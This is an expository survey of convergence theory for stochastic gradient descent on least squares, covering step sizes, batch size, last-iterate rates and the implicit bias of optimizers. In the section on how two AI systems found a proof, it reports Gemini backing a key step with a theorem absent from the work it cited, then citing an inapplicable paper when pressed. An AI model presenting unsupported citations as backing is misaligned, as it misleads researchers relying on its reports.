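For least squares of lower rank, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n can serve as μ. The bound can be loose. In case C with η = 0.1, it puts the floor at 0.39, while the true long-run value is about 0.06. But it still shows that, with the best fixed step size for a target squared distance ε, the number of steps needed grows like log(1/ε) if σ is zero and roughly like 1/ε if it isn't.

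The Kaczmarz method has a further problem on inconsistent data if the feature vectors differ in length. It divides each equation by the length of its feature vector, which doesn't change an exact solution but does change the least-squares solution when the equations disagree. Needell and colleagues show that with uniform sampling the method moves toward the minimiser of a reweighted loss, so smaller steps bring it closer to that point rather than to the minimiser of the original loss.

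### Removing the floor

One remedy is to shrink the step size during training. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the weights might stop short of a solution, but fast enough that the accumulated noise dies out. Steps proportional to 1/k, where k counts the steps, do both. Chen and Nakatsukasa (2024), in *Eigen-componentwise convergence of SGD for quadratic programming*, analyse steps of the form a/(b + k) for least squares. After k steps, the expected error along a singular direction with singular value s is at most (b/(b + k))^(as²) times its initial size. This bound decays as a power of k, whereas a fixed step would give geometric decay. If as² is 0.1, for example, the bound guarantees that the expected error has halved only once b + k reaches 1,024 times b. On consistent data the noise vanishes even with a fixed step, so shrinking the steps gives up the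 geometric rate unnecessarily.

The other remedy is to average the weights over many steps. Under squared loss the gradient is linear in the weights, so the expected weights follow the gradient descent path exactly, even when the data are inconsistent. The weights at individual steps scatter around the limit of that path, and their average converges to it. In case C with η = 1/2, the loss at late steps averages 2, but the loss of the averaged weights tends to 1. Tail averaging leaves out the early steps so that the starting point does not distort the average.

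For other convex losses, a fixed step can make the weights scatter around a point slightly off the minimum, so averaging them doesn't always suffice. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, combine averaging with a step size chosen for the planned length of the run. When the noise at the minimum is nonzero, they use a step proportional to 1/√T for a long run of T steps, and the excess loss of the averaged weights falls at the rate 1/√T with high probability.

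### How large the step can be

Even when the system is consistent, a step size that works for gradient descent can be too large for SGD. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two perpendicular feature vectors, (√κ, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 0. With κ = 4 and the paper's illustrative step size, gradient descent multiplies the first weight by −0.1 at each step. SGD multiplies it by −1.2 whenever it uses the first example, because that example's loss is steeper in this direction than the average loss. The weight therefore grows in magnitude until the step size is cut.

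For consistent data, the upper limit on a fixed step size is 2/β if SGD uses one example at a time. With a smaller step, the distance to a shared minimiser never grows, whichever examples the algorithm picks. Galli and colleagues prove this for smooth convex losses in general. The usual choice is 1/β. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, Dereziński and Dong (2026) describe this choice as often the most effective in practice and prove bounds for it that do not involve the condition number.

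Some step sizes are set during training. The stochastic Polyak step size is the sampled example's excess loss divided by the squared norm of its gradient. For squared loss with an attainable minimum of zero, this is 1/(2‖xᵢ‖²), half the Kaczmarz step.

Theorems that cover non-convex losses permit only much smaller steps. Vaswani and colleagues use a strong growth condition, under which the squared gradient norm, averaged over examples, is at most ρ times the squared gradient norm of the average loss. In case A the smallest valid ρ is 4. Their theorem for losses that also satisfy the PL inequality then prescribes a step size of 1/6 and guarantees that each step multiplies the expected loss by at most 11/12. With a step size of 1/2, the factor is 5/8.

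Bassily and colleagues assume the PL inequality and interpolation but not the growth condition, and their proof supports the same step of 1/6 here. The step size printed in their theorem is twice as large, which is an error. For a single example whose only feature is 1, the printed step size is 2, and the weight alternates between two values forever.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, can match the accelerated rate of full-gradient methods up to a factor that depends on ρ. For least squares, that factor can cancel the gain from acceleration. If all feature vectors have the same length, ρ equals β/μ, where μ is now the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. The accelerated guarantee is then always weaker than the one for plain SGD. In case A, the guaranteed convergence factor is about 0.86 per step with momentum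 and 0.75 without it.

### How batch size changes the rate

Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, work out how the best fixed step depends on the batch size m when the data are consistent. Their analysis of squared loss allows any rank. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. If the algorithm draws each batch at random with replacement, their bound guarantees convergence for any step size below

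2m/(β + (m − 1)Λ)

For batch size m = 1, the step-size limit is 2/β. As m grows, it approaches 2/Λ, the limit for gradient descent on the average loss. Up to a critical batch size of about β/Λ + 1, the best step size grows almost in proportion to m, and doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of steps. Increasing the batch size beyond this point can reduce the number of steps by at most a further factor of 4.

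For 10,000 examples with feature vectors of length 1, Λ = 0.1 and a smallest nonzero eigenvalue of 0.00001, the critical batch size is about 11. The table gives the formulas' predictions.

| Batch size | Best step size | Steps needed, relative to batch size 1 | Example gradients needed, relative to batch size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 1/33 | 3 |
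| 1,000 | 20 | 1/39 | 25 |
| all 10,000 (gradient descent) | 20 | 1/40 | 250 |

A batch size of 1 always needs the fewest example gradients under this bound. On hardware that computes several gradients at once, a batch near the critical size is better because it needs far fewer steps for almost the same total work. The advantage of stochastic gradient descent over gradient descent depends on the data having many similar examples. Case A has only two examples, and gradient descent is slightly faster per example gradient. One full step uses two gradients and cuts the squared distance to 1/4 of its starting value, while two Kaczmarz steps cut it to about 0.39 on average.

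Ma and colleagues tested the predictions on kernel models, which are linear in a very large set of features, using 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, one of handwritten digits and two of speech. Batch size 1 gave the lowest training error for a given number of passes through the data. Doubling their recommended step size consistently made training diverge, so the recommendation was within a factor of two of the largest usable step. They suggest that the same analysis explains the "linear scaling rule" for neural networks, which increases the step size in proportion to the batch size, but that explanation assumes training is already close to an exact fit.

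Consistency also removes the need for variance reduction, which stores or recomputes old gradients to cancel the sampling noise. Ma and colleagues compare the known bounds and find that plain SGD needs about β/μ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, while popular variance-reduced methods need about n + β/μ.

### What happens in a single run

Most of these rates describe an average over many possible runs. Galli and colleagues study guarantees for a single run with strongly convex losses. A general bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can keep the full exponential rate if it includes a factor of 1/δ. Reducing that factor to 1/√δ roughly halves the exponent. They prove that a trade-off of this kind is necessary, because there are rare runs in which every sampled gradient is zero and the weights don't move.

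Some runs in Case A behave much like this. With probability 1/1,024, the algorithm picks the first example in each of the first ten steps. It fits that example on the first step and then doesn't change its estimate, so its squared distance from the solution is still 1.5 after ten steps, when the average over all runs has fallen to about 0.01.

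## How fast is stochastic gradient descent when the data are badly conditioned?

On consistent data, each step of the randomized Kaczmarz method multiplies the expected squared weight error by at most 1 − λmin/S, where S is the sum of the squared entries of X. When λmin is tiny, this factor is so close to 1 that the guarantee is useless for a run of realistic length. Another kind of guarantee does not depend on λmin and bounds the prediction error after T steps by a constant times a negative power of T. In the spring of 2025, the best proved rate for the final weights of SGD with its most natural fixed step size was T^(−1/4). By June 2026 it was 1/T, the best possible.

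### What a tiny singular value does to the rate

Case D has the near-duplicate feature matrix from the earlier sections, with rows (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1.001), but its labels are 1, 2 and 1, so the only weights that fit exactly are (1,2,0). With λmin at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and S at about 6, each step multiplies the bound on the squared weight error by about 1 − 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, so halving the bound takes 25 million steps.

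This also bounds the residual, because its squared length is at most λmax times the squared weight error. At zero weights, where the descent starts, the squared residual is 6. The bound stays above 6 for the first 49 million steps, so during those steps it doesn't guarantee that the predictions have improved.

The method itself does much better. After about a hundred steps, the weights are typically close to (0,1,1), which gives predictions of 1, 2 and 1.001. The remaining weight error is large, but it lies almost entirely in a direction that hardly affects the predictions.

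Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, call the strong convexity of such problems "a lure". The geometric rate describes SGD only after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. In case D with η = 1/2, that is 36 million steps. With infinitely many features, as in many kernel models, the eigenvalues usually have no positive lower bound, in which case there is no geometric rate.

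### Why the last iterate is harder than the average

A bound without λmin is easy to prove for the average over a run. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the nearest exact fit. The previous section showed that a Kaczmarz step lowers the expected squared weight error by the squared length of the current residual divided by S. The squared weight error starts at D² and cannot go below zero, so all these reductions together come to at most D². Averaged over the starting weights and the T sets of weights that follow, the expected squared residual is therefore at most

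SD²/(T + 1)

Dereziński and Dong give this argument for a wider class of methods. The same bound holds if we average the weights themselves or stop at a step chosen uniformly at random.

The expected loss can rise during SGD, even on consistent data. If it never rose, as with gradient descent at a suitable step size, the last iterate would be at least as good as the average, and the same bound would cover it. In case A with labels 1 and −1, for example, the loss at zero weights is 1. A Kaczmarz step on either example fits that example exactly but increases the size of the other's error from 1 to 1.5. The loss therefore rises to 1.125 whichever example the method picks, even though the weights move closer to the solution.

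Varre and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise and note that it makes the standard proofs fail, since they rely on a quantity that decreases at every step. Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020), in *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bounded the smallest expected loss reached during the run and posed as an open question whether the last iterate satisfies the same bound. The question matters because people usually keep the last iterate.

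### From T^(−1/4) to 1/T

The difficulty depends on the step size. In 2021, Varre and colleagues proved that the expected loss of the last iterate falls like log(T)/T after T steps if the step size is about 1/(β log T), where β is the largest squared length of a feature vector. This requires fixing T in advance and taking smaller steps for longer runs. The result does not cover the *greedy step size*, η = 1/β. If all feature vectors have the same length, a greedy step fits the sampled example exactly, as the Kaczmarz method does.

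The first rate for the greedy step came from work on continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks and may lose accuracy on earlier ones. Suppose each task is a linear regression and the learner runs gradient descent on it until it fits. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* shows that learning one task then amounts to a single SGD step on a modified squared loss. The step size is exactly 1/β, so a theorem restricted to smaller steps would not apply. For step size η, the paper bounds the loss of the last iterate by the average loss along the run times a factor of order T^(ηβ(1 − ηβ/4)). This factor is constant for a step of 1/(β log T), but it is T^(3/4) for the greedy step. Since the average loss falls like 1/T, the bound on the last iterate's loss for the greedy step is of order T^(−1/4).

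Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, improved the rate to T^(−1/2). They began with a known technique that weights each step so that all the losses except the last cancel. At the greedy step size, the coefficient of the final loss is negative, so the standard argument gives no bound. They made the coefficient positive with a sharper inequality for smooth convex functions, which includes a term for how much the gradient changes between two points. A first version gave T^(−2/5), and more careful handling of that term gave T^(−1/2). Their theorem holds for any smooth convex losses that share a minimiser, and they prove the same rate for a single pass over shuffled data.

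For squared loss, Dereziński and Dong proved a rate of T^(−3/4) in April 2026. They tracked a matrix that describes how the expected error evolves and, at each step, replaced part of it with a simpler matrix scaled by its largest eigenvalue. This left an elementary but difficult inequality about sums, which they proved with help from ChatGPT Pro. The exponent can be raised to 0.751. They also showed that their recursion cannot give an exponent above 0.753, so a larger one needed a different argument.

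With the constants in the published theorems, guaranteeing an expected average loss of at most 1% of βD² takes about 340 million greedy steps under the T^(−1/4) bound, 90,000 under the T^(−1/2) bound, and 299 under the June 2026 theorem.

### How two AI systems found the proof

Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, describe how they improved the exponent of 1/T in the rate from 3/4 to 1. They first asked two publicly available models, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and Gemini Deep Think 3.1, to prove or refute the 1/T rate without further help. After 93 minutes, ChatGPT answered that the problem appeared to be open and cited their own April paper. After several hours, Gemini answered that the rate holds, but its proof relied for the key inequality on a theorem that is not in the work it cited. When pressed, it cited a real paper on similar inequalities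 that doesn't cover the case they needed.

Gemini's answer nevertheless contained the idea that worked, which was to restate the problem as a bound on the difference between successive powers of an operator. Functional analysts have studied this kind of question, but it had not come up in research on SGD. The authors summarised this briefly for ChatGPT, which checked the conjectured inequality numerically, pointed out that it did not follow directly from Gemini's references, and proved it after further prompting. The authors verified the proof and rewrote it for clarity.

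Later, ChatGPT sometimes proved the original claim without Gemini's hints in the prompt. The authors can't tell whether this was due to chance, an update to the model or something it had retained from earlier chats. They also think human researchers would very likely have settled the problem with enough time. Both attempts at an autonomous proof had failed, though, and humans changed the outcome by passing an idea from one system to the other.

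### The theorem

When the data are consistent, every step multiplies the weight error e by a matrix B. For a Kaczmarz step on example i, B = I − xᵢxᵢᵀ/‖xᵢ‖², which removes the component of e along xᵢ. For SGD with η at most 1/β, B = I − ηxᵢxᵢᵀ. Both are *positive contractions*, meaning symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the components of e along their eigenvectors but never reverse them.

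The error operator Φ turns a symmetric matrix M into the average of BMB over the random choice of example:

Φ(M) = E[BMB]

Let M(T) be the result of applying Φ T times to M. If the initial weight error is e₀, the expected squared weight error after T steps is e₀ᵀI(T)e₀, where I is the identity matrix.

The theorem holds for any random positive contraction B, any symmetric M and any T:

‖M(T) − M(T + 1)‖ ≤ 3‖M‖/(T + 1)

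Here ‖M‖ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of M. With M = I, it follows that step T + 1 lowers the expected squared weight error by at most 3D²/(T + 1). For the Kaczmarz method, that reduction is also the expected squared residual after T steps, divided by S. Writing r(T) for this residual, we get

E‖r(T)‖² ≤ 3SD²/(T + 1)

This is three times the bound for the average. In case D, D² is 5 and the right-hand side is about 90/(T + 1). It drops below the initial value of 6 after 15 steps and is 0.09 after 1,000. The geometric bound takes about 200 million steps to get that low.

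Dereziński and Dong derive a similar result for SGD with the greedy step, showing that the expected average loss is at most 3βD²/(T + 1). Their assumption concerns the average size of the feature vectors and allows a few of them to be very long. For those vectors, I − ηxᵢxᵢᵀ has a negative eigenvalue, so the theorem as proved does not apply. With a finite dataset, setting β to the largest squared length avoids this problem.

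### The proof, starting with a single number

Suppose first that each step multiplies the expected squared error by the same number q, between 0 and 1. As fractions of the initial value, the reductions at steps 1, 2, …, T + 1 are

1 − q, (1 − q)q, …, (1 − q)q^T

For 0 ≤ q ≤ 1, the terms (1 − q)q^t with t = 0, …, T never increase, and they add up to 1 − q^(T + 1), which is at most 1. The last term, (1 − q)q^T, is no larger than their average, so it is at most 1/(T + 1).

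For matrices, the reductions can increase. In case A with labels 1 and −1, the first Kaczmarz step lowers the squared weight error by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, and the second lowers it by 0.5625 on average. We therefore cannot assume that the last reduction is no larger than the earlier ones. The proof instead gets its average by deleting steps.

**The leave-one-out identity.** Draw T + 1 steps with matrices B₁, B₂ and so on. Let W be the product of all of them, with later steps on the left, and let Oⱼ be the same product with Bⱼ left out. The draws are independent and identically distributed, so a run with any one step deleted has the same distribution as an ordinary run of T steps. The expected value of OⱼMOⱼᵀ is therefore M(T) for every j, while the expected value of WMWᵀ is M(T + 1). Averaging over the T + 1 possible deletions gives

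M(T) − M(T + 1) = (1/(T + 1)) E Σⱼ(OⱼMOⱼᵀ − WMWᵀ)

This gives the factor 1/(T + 1). It remains to show that the sum has norm at most 3‖M‖, regardless of the number of terms. The proof uses randomness only in the identity, so from here on the matrices can be any fixed sequence of positive contractions.

Let Aⱼ = Oⱼ − W be the effect of deleting step j. It equals the full product with Bⱼ replaced by I − Bⱼ. Each term of the sum then splits into three parts:

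WMAⱼᵀ + AⱼMWᵀ + AⱼMAⱼᵀ

Since W has norm at most 1, the first two parts follow once we prove that the sum of the Aⱼ has norm at most 1, and the third follows once we prove the same bound for the sum of the AⱼAⱼᵀ.

**The Cauchy estimate.** If the matrices are just numbers qⱼ between 0 and 1, the first sum adds up terms in which one factor qⱼ has become 1 − qⱼ. This is the probability that exactly one of T + 1 independent events happens, when event j has probability 1 − qⱼ, so it cannot exceed 1. Matrices that do not commute have no such interpretation, and ChatGPT's proof uses complex analysis instead. Consider the polynomial

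f(z) = (q₁ + z(1 − q₁))(q₂ + z(1 − q₂))…

with one factor for each step. By the product rule, its derivative at z = 0 is exactly the sum we want to bound. If z is a complex number of absolute value 1, every factor has absolute value at most 1, and so does f(z). Cauchy's estimate states that a function that is analytic on a disc of radius 1 and bounded by 1 on its edge has a derivative of at most 1 at the centre. Nothing similar holds for smooth functions of a real variable, which can be bounded and still be arbitrarily steep. For matrices, the factors become Bⱼ + z(I − Bⱼ), whose norm is also at most 1, and the rest of the argument carries over.

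**The telescoping bound.** In the scalar case, the effect of deleting step j is (1 − qⱼ) times all the other factors. We square this and drop the factors from before step j, which can only make it larger. Since (1 − qⱼ)² ≤ 1 − qⱼ², the result is at most the product of qᵢ² over i > j minus the same product over i ≥ j. When we sum these differences over j, consecutive products cancel and the total is at most 1. The matrix version works the same way because Bⱼ and I − Bⱼ commute, even if different steps do not.

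The three parts contribute at most ‖M‖ each, which gives the constant 3.

### Why no faster rate is possible

The theorem's 1/T rate cannot be improved, and its constant 3 is within a factor of about 8 of the best possible. A dataset of T + 1 perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, with label 1 for the first example and 0 for the others, shows this. If the weights start at zero, only the first prediction is wrong, and it stays wrong until the method picks that example. The probability that T random picks all miss it is (T/(T + 1))^T, which is at least 1/e, or about 0.37, so the expected squared residual after T steps is also at least 1/e. The theorem's bound is 3 here, because S = T + 1 and D = 1.

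The condition number in this construction is 1, so the slow convergence comes from a data point the method has not yet sampled. On any fixed dataset, the error eventually falls geometrically, but the lower bound uses a larger dataset for each longer run. This is valid because the theorem covers datasets of every size at once. Attia and colleagues had already named a lower bound of order 1/T as the target for the greedy step.

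### Larger steps and other losses

The June proof stops at η = 1/β. Above that, a step on the longest feature vector overshoots, and its matrix is no longer a positive contraction. In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, extended the 1/T rate to every fixed step size below 2/β. For consistent least squares, they bound the expected average loss by

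(10 − βη)D²/(2η(2 − βη)³T)

At the greedy step this bound is 4.5βD²/T, slightly weaker than the June bound. It grows quickly as η approaches 2/β, reaching about 2,100βD²/T at η = 1.9/β. The paper leaves open how the best bound depends on the distance between η and 2/β.

The proof starts from the same deletion identity but needs no complex analysis. It compares an ordinary run with one that omits a single step and otherwise uses the same examples. When the step size is below 2/β, a step on the same example never moves the two runs further apart, so their final distance is at most the length of the omitted step. The expected total of the squared step lengths is bounded, which bounds one part of the sum. For the rest, the proof follows the weight error forwards through the run and an arbitrary test vector backwards through the same matrices. The total squared length that each loses is at most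 its initial squared length, which limits the combined effect of all the deletions.

For other convex losses, a step no longer multiplies the error by a fixed matrix, so the effects of separate deletions don't just add. Schliserman and Koren instead delete blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive steps. This links the last iterate to the average through about log₂T comparisons, whereas earlier proofs compared it with many more past iterates. The resulting rate is 1/T times the cube of a logarithm, and it's unknown whether the logarithms are necessary. The constant is 1,056, so at the greedy step the older T^(−1/2) bound is smaller for any run shorter than about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The new theorem also covers inconsistent data, with an added error floor proportional, up to logarithms, to η and to the noise at the minimum.

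The table gives the power of 1/T in each bound on the last iterate, for three fixed step sizes.

| Result | Losses | η = 0.5/β | η = 1/β | η = 1.5/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* | squared | 9/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Attia and colleagues | smooth convex | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | squared | 0.751 | 0.751 | none |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | squared | 1 | 1 | none |
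| Schliserman and Koren | squared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schliserman and Koren | smooth convex | 1, up to logarithms | 1, up to logarithms | 1, up to logarithms |

The results apply directly to continual learning. If the tasks arrive in random order and one set of weights fits them all, the expected loss on earlier tasks after k tasks is at most a constant times 1/k. An unfavourable fixed order can keep that loss from going to zero.

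### What the bounds cover

These theorems bound the prediction error on the training examples, but the weights can converge much more slowly. In case D, the expected weights follow the path of gradient descent, so their error in the slowest direction shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − λmin/S per Kaczmarz step. After a million steps, the theorem guarantees that the expected squared residual is at most 0.00009, but the expected squared distance of the weights from the exact fit (1,2,0), which started at 5, is still at least 2.8. Making the third example an even closer copy of the first would slow the weights further without affecting the guarantee for the predictions.

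Berthier and colleagues describe the same gap for models with infinitely many features. Their rates depend on an exponent α, which is larger when the solution and the feature vectors have smaller components along directions with small eigenvalues. The squared weight error falls roughly like T^(−α) and the prediction error roughly like T^(−α−1). As α approaches zero, the prediction error still falls about as fast as 1/T, but the weights can converge more slowly than any fixed power of T. With finitely many features, both errors eventually fall geometrically, but the power laws may better describe runs of moderate length.

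Like the geometric rate, the 1/T bounds require consistent data but not full row rank, because the proof uses only the existence of an exact fit. In case B, S is 6 and D² is 2, so the expected squared residual is at most 36/(T + 1) despite the duplicate row. The bounds do not apply to case C, which has no exact fit.

Some badly conditioned problems remain hard even without λmin in the bound, because D can be very large. Changing the third label in case D from 1 to 3 gives the near-duplicate problem from the first section, whose only exact fit is (−1999, −1998, 2000). This makes D² about 12 million and the bound about 216 million/(T + 1). The squared residual is 14 at zero weights, so the bound stays above its starting value for the first 15 million steps.

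## Which of the many global optima is reached?

When the features outnumber the examples, consistent data have infinitely many exact fits. In case A, where the feature vectors are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) and the labels are 1 and 2, these fits form the line (1 − t, 2 − t, t). They all have zero loss, so the loss can't determine which one an algorithm reaches. Gradient descent and SGD converge to the exact fit closest to their starting weights. Other methods reach different fits, and Adam, the most popular of them, often doesn't converge if its step size is fixed.

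### The closest exact fit

The gradient Xᵀr is a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the feature vectors. Each gradient descent step therefore moves the weights by such a sum, and each SGD step moves them by a multiple of one feature vector. After any number of steps, the total movement from the starting weights w₀ lies in the row span of X, the set of all weighted sums of feature vectors.

Suppose the weights converge to an exact fit w*, as they do on consistent data with a suitable step size. Then w* − w₀ lies in the row span too. Let v be any other exact fit. Since Xv = Xw*, the difference v − w* has zero inner product with every feature vector, so it is perpendicular to the whole row span. By Pythagoras,

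‖v − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v − w*‖²

and w* is closer to the start than v is. If the weights start at zero, w* is the minimum-norm solution.

The proof needs an exact fit but not full row rank, so case B, with its duplicate row, ends where case A does. If X does have full row rank, the end point is

w* = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

The same argument shows that, on inconsistent data, gradient descent converges to the minimiser of the loss closest to its starting point. In case C, starting from zero, that minimiser is (⅔, ⅔, 1⅓).

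*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits the result to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out that step size and batch size don't affect the end point, provided the method reaches an exact fit, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. The squared loss can also be replaced, without changing the end point, by another loss with a unique minimum at the correct prediction, such as the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors.

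The route can still differ, which matters if training stops early. Wu and colleagues study SGD with a fairly large step size that is later reduced, when d is much larger than n. The large steps fit the directions with small eigenvalues but overshoot in those with large eigenvalues, so the last errors to disappear lie along the large-eigenvalue directions, rather than the small-eigenvalue directions as in gradient descent. At the same training loss, SGD's weights are therefore closer to the solution. In case A, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a squared weight error of 0.02 along the direction with eigenvalue 1, but only 0.0067 along the direction with eigenvalue 3.

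### Two starting points in case A

Gradient descent in case A ends at (0,1,1) when it starts from (0,0,0), and at (1,2,0) when it starts from (1,1,−1). The two starts differ by a vector that X maps to zero, so both runs begin with the residual (−1,−2). Each residual depends only on the previous one, so the two runs have the same residuals, and therefore the same training error, at every step.

However, the first model predicts 1 on the new input (0,0,1), and the second predicts 0. Starting from (c, c, −c) gives the end point (c, 1 + c, 1 − c) and the prediction 1 − c, which can be any number. The data determine the prediction only for inputs in the row span. For example, (1,1,2) is the sum of the two training inputs, so every exact fit predicts 3 for it.

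A theorem that the training loss converges to zero does not determine which function is learned. When there are more features than examples, the starting weights have a component orthogonal to the row span of the feature matrix, unless they are chosen to lie within that span. Gradient descent never changes this component. If the starting weights are random, it adds a random contribution to the predictions for new inputs, however long training continues.

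### Mirror descent and fixed preconditioners

Mirror descent replaces ordinary distance with another measure of closeness. It uses a strongly convex function ψ, called the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of to w:

∇ψ(new w) = ∇ψ(w) − ηXᵀr

Now it is ∇ψ(w) that moves only within the row span. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if mirror descent reaches an exact fit, it is the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start:

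D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀)

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², this is half the squared distance, and mirror descent is gradient descent.

A weighted sum of squares gives gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient the same way at every step. If we divide the third weight's step by 4 in case A and start from zero, the method reaches (½, 1½, ½), the exact fit that minimises w₁² + w₂² + 4w₃². Plain gradient descent gives the same predictions if we halve the third feature. The "closest" exact fit therefore depends on the features' units.

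Another choice is the entropy potential, the sum of w log w − w over the weights, which keeps every weight positive. The resulting method, called exponentiated gradient descent, multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. In case A, its end point when started from (1,1,1) must have the form (p, q, pq), and the only exact fit of this form with positive weights is (√2 − 1, √2, 2 − √2).

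| Method in case A | Start | End point | Prediction for (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0,0,0) | (0,1,1) | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1,1,−1) | (1,2,0) | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (1,1,1) | (0.33, 1.33, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Exponentiated gradient | (1,1,1) | (0.41, 1.41, 0.59) | 0.59 |
| Third weight's step divided by 4 | (0,0,0) | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

None of these answers is best for every problem. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, study exact fits that minimise a convex function, for Gaussian data with more features than examples. They find the function that gives the lowest test error under certain conditions. This function depends on information that the training loss does not contain, such as the distribution of the true weights.

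The Bregman divergence description can fail for close relatives of mirror descent. Gunasekar and colleagues show that adding momentum to w itself, rather than to ∇ψ(w), can change the end point. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the current weights. If that matrix comes from a potential, the method matches mirror descent, but only in the limit of infinitesimal steps. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for its length, with length measured in some chosen norm. In an example with two training points and three features, it doesn't end at the exact fit closest to its starting point in that norm, even as the step size tends to zero.

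### Preconditioners that transform the gradient

Dual space preconditioning, introduced earlier, applies a fixed function ∇K, the gradient of a convex function K, to the loss gradient before each step. Ghane and colleagues prove convergence and also study which exact fit such methods reach. This depends on whether the transformed gradient stays in the row span.

The method reaches the same optimum as gradient descent if K depends only on the gradient's length, because each step is then a multiple of the gradient. Gradient clipping and a smoothed form of normalised gradient descent both meet this condition, so they reach that optimum for any batch size. With several outputs, the weights form a matrix, and some preconditioners that mix the outputs also keep the steps in the row span. Full-batch training with these preconditioners reaches the same optimum as gradient descent.

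If the function treats the coordinates separately, the end point generally depends on the step size. Ghane and colleagues work through an example with one training point, (1,2), with label 0 and starting weights (1,1). Their preconditioner adds to each gradient entry a second copy, moved towards zero by 1 and set to zero if the entry is smaller than that. The first gradient is (3,6), so the first step is −η(5,11), which is not a multiple of the feature vector. For η between 5/54 and 7/54, all later gradient entries are too small for the extra term to matter, and the method continues as gradient descent. It ends at

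((2 + 2η)/5, −(1 + η)/5)

while gradient descent from the same start ends at (0.4, −0.2). With η = 0.1, both weights are 10% larger in size than gradient descent's.

A simplified version of Adam divides each gradient entry by a positive constant ε plus the entry's absolute value. While the entries are much larger than ε, each update moves every weight by about the step size η. Once they are much smaller, the method is close to gradient descent with step size η/ε. The paper proves that this method converges when η is small enough relative to ε. In an experiment with 100 examples and 200 features, different step sizes led to different end points, all about equally far from gradient descent's solution.

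The theory limits the distance between the preconditioned method's end point and gradient descent's to at most a constant times the distance from the starting weights to gradient descent's end point. When fine-tuning starts from weights that are already close to an exact fit, the choice of method can therefore change the end point only slightly, unless the constant is large.

### One shared step size or one per weight

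AdaGrad-Norm, the version of AdaGrad with one shared step size, keeps a running total b² of the squared gradient lengths and moves the weights by −(η/b) times the gradient, so its step size shrinks as gradients accumulate. Each step is a multiple of the gradient, so if the method reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights. *Linear Convergence of Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Xie, Wu and Ward, 2020) proves linear convergence for full-batch training under the PL inequality, which least squares satisfies at any rank. If the initial step size is too large, the error may grow at first, but the large gradients raise b until the steps are small enough, so the user need not know the largest eigenvalue in advance.

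The more common version of AdaGrad keeps a separate total for each weight and divides that weight's gradient entry by the square root of its total. This can take the weights out of the row span. If both labels in case A are 1 and the weights start at zero, the two residuals stay equal, so the gradient is always a multiple of (1,1,2). The third entry is twice as large as the others, but its divisor is too, so all three weights move by the same amount and end at (½,½,½), whereas AdaGrad-Norm and gradient descent end at (⅓,⅓,⅔).

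This is an instance of a lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). The lemma states that if some multiple of the sign vector of Xᵀy fits the labels exactly, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge to it from zero weights. With a fixed step size, RMSProp and Adam may not converge, but that multiple is the only point they could converge to. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) gives another explicit case, AdaGrad with a single training example, where the end point can again differ from gradient descent's.

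With the original labels 1 and 2, no multiple of the sign vector fits the data. AdaGrad started from zero then ends near (0.15, 1.15, 0.85) with η = ½ and near (0.21, 1.21, 0.79) with η = 1. This example supports Gunasekar and colleagues, who did not expect that AdaGrad's end point under squared loss could be described independently of the step size.

Methods with a separate step size for each weight also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the feature vectors and the starting weights together, gradient descent learns the same function as before, but AdaGrad and Adam generally don't. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that, with infinitesimal steps, a method with one step size shared by all weights follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed.

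### Does Adam converge with a fixed step size?

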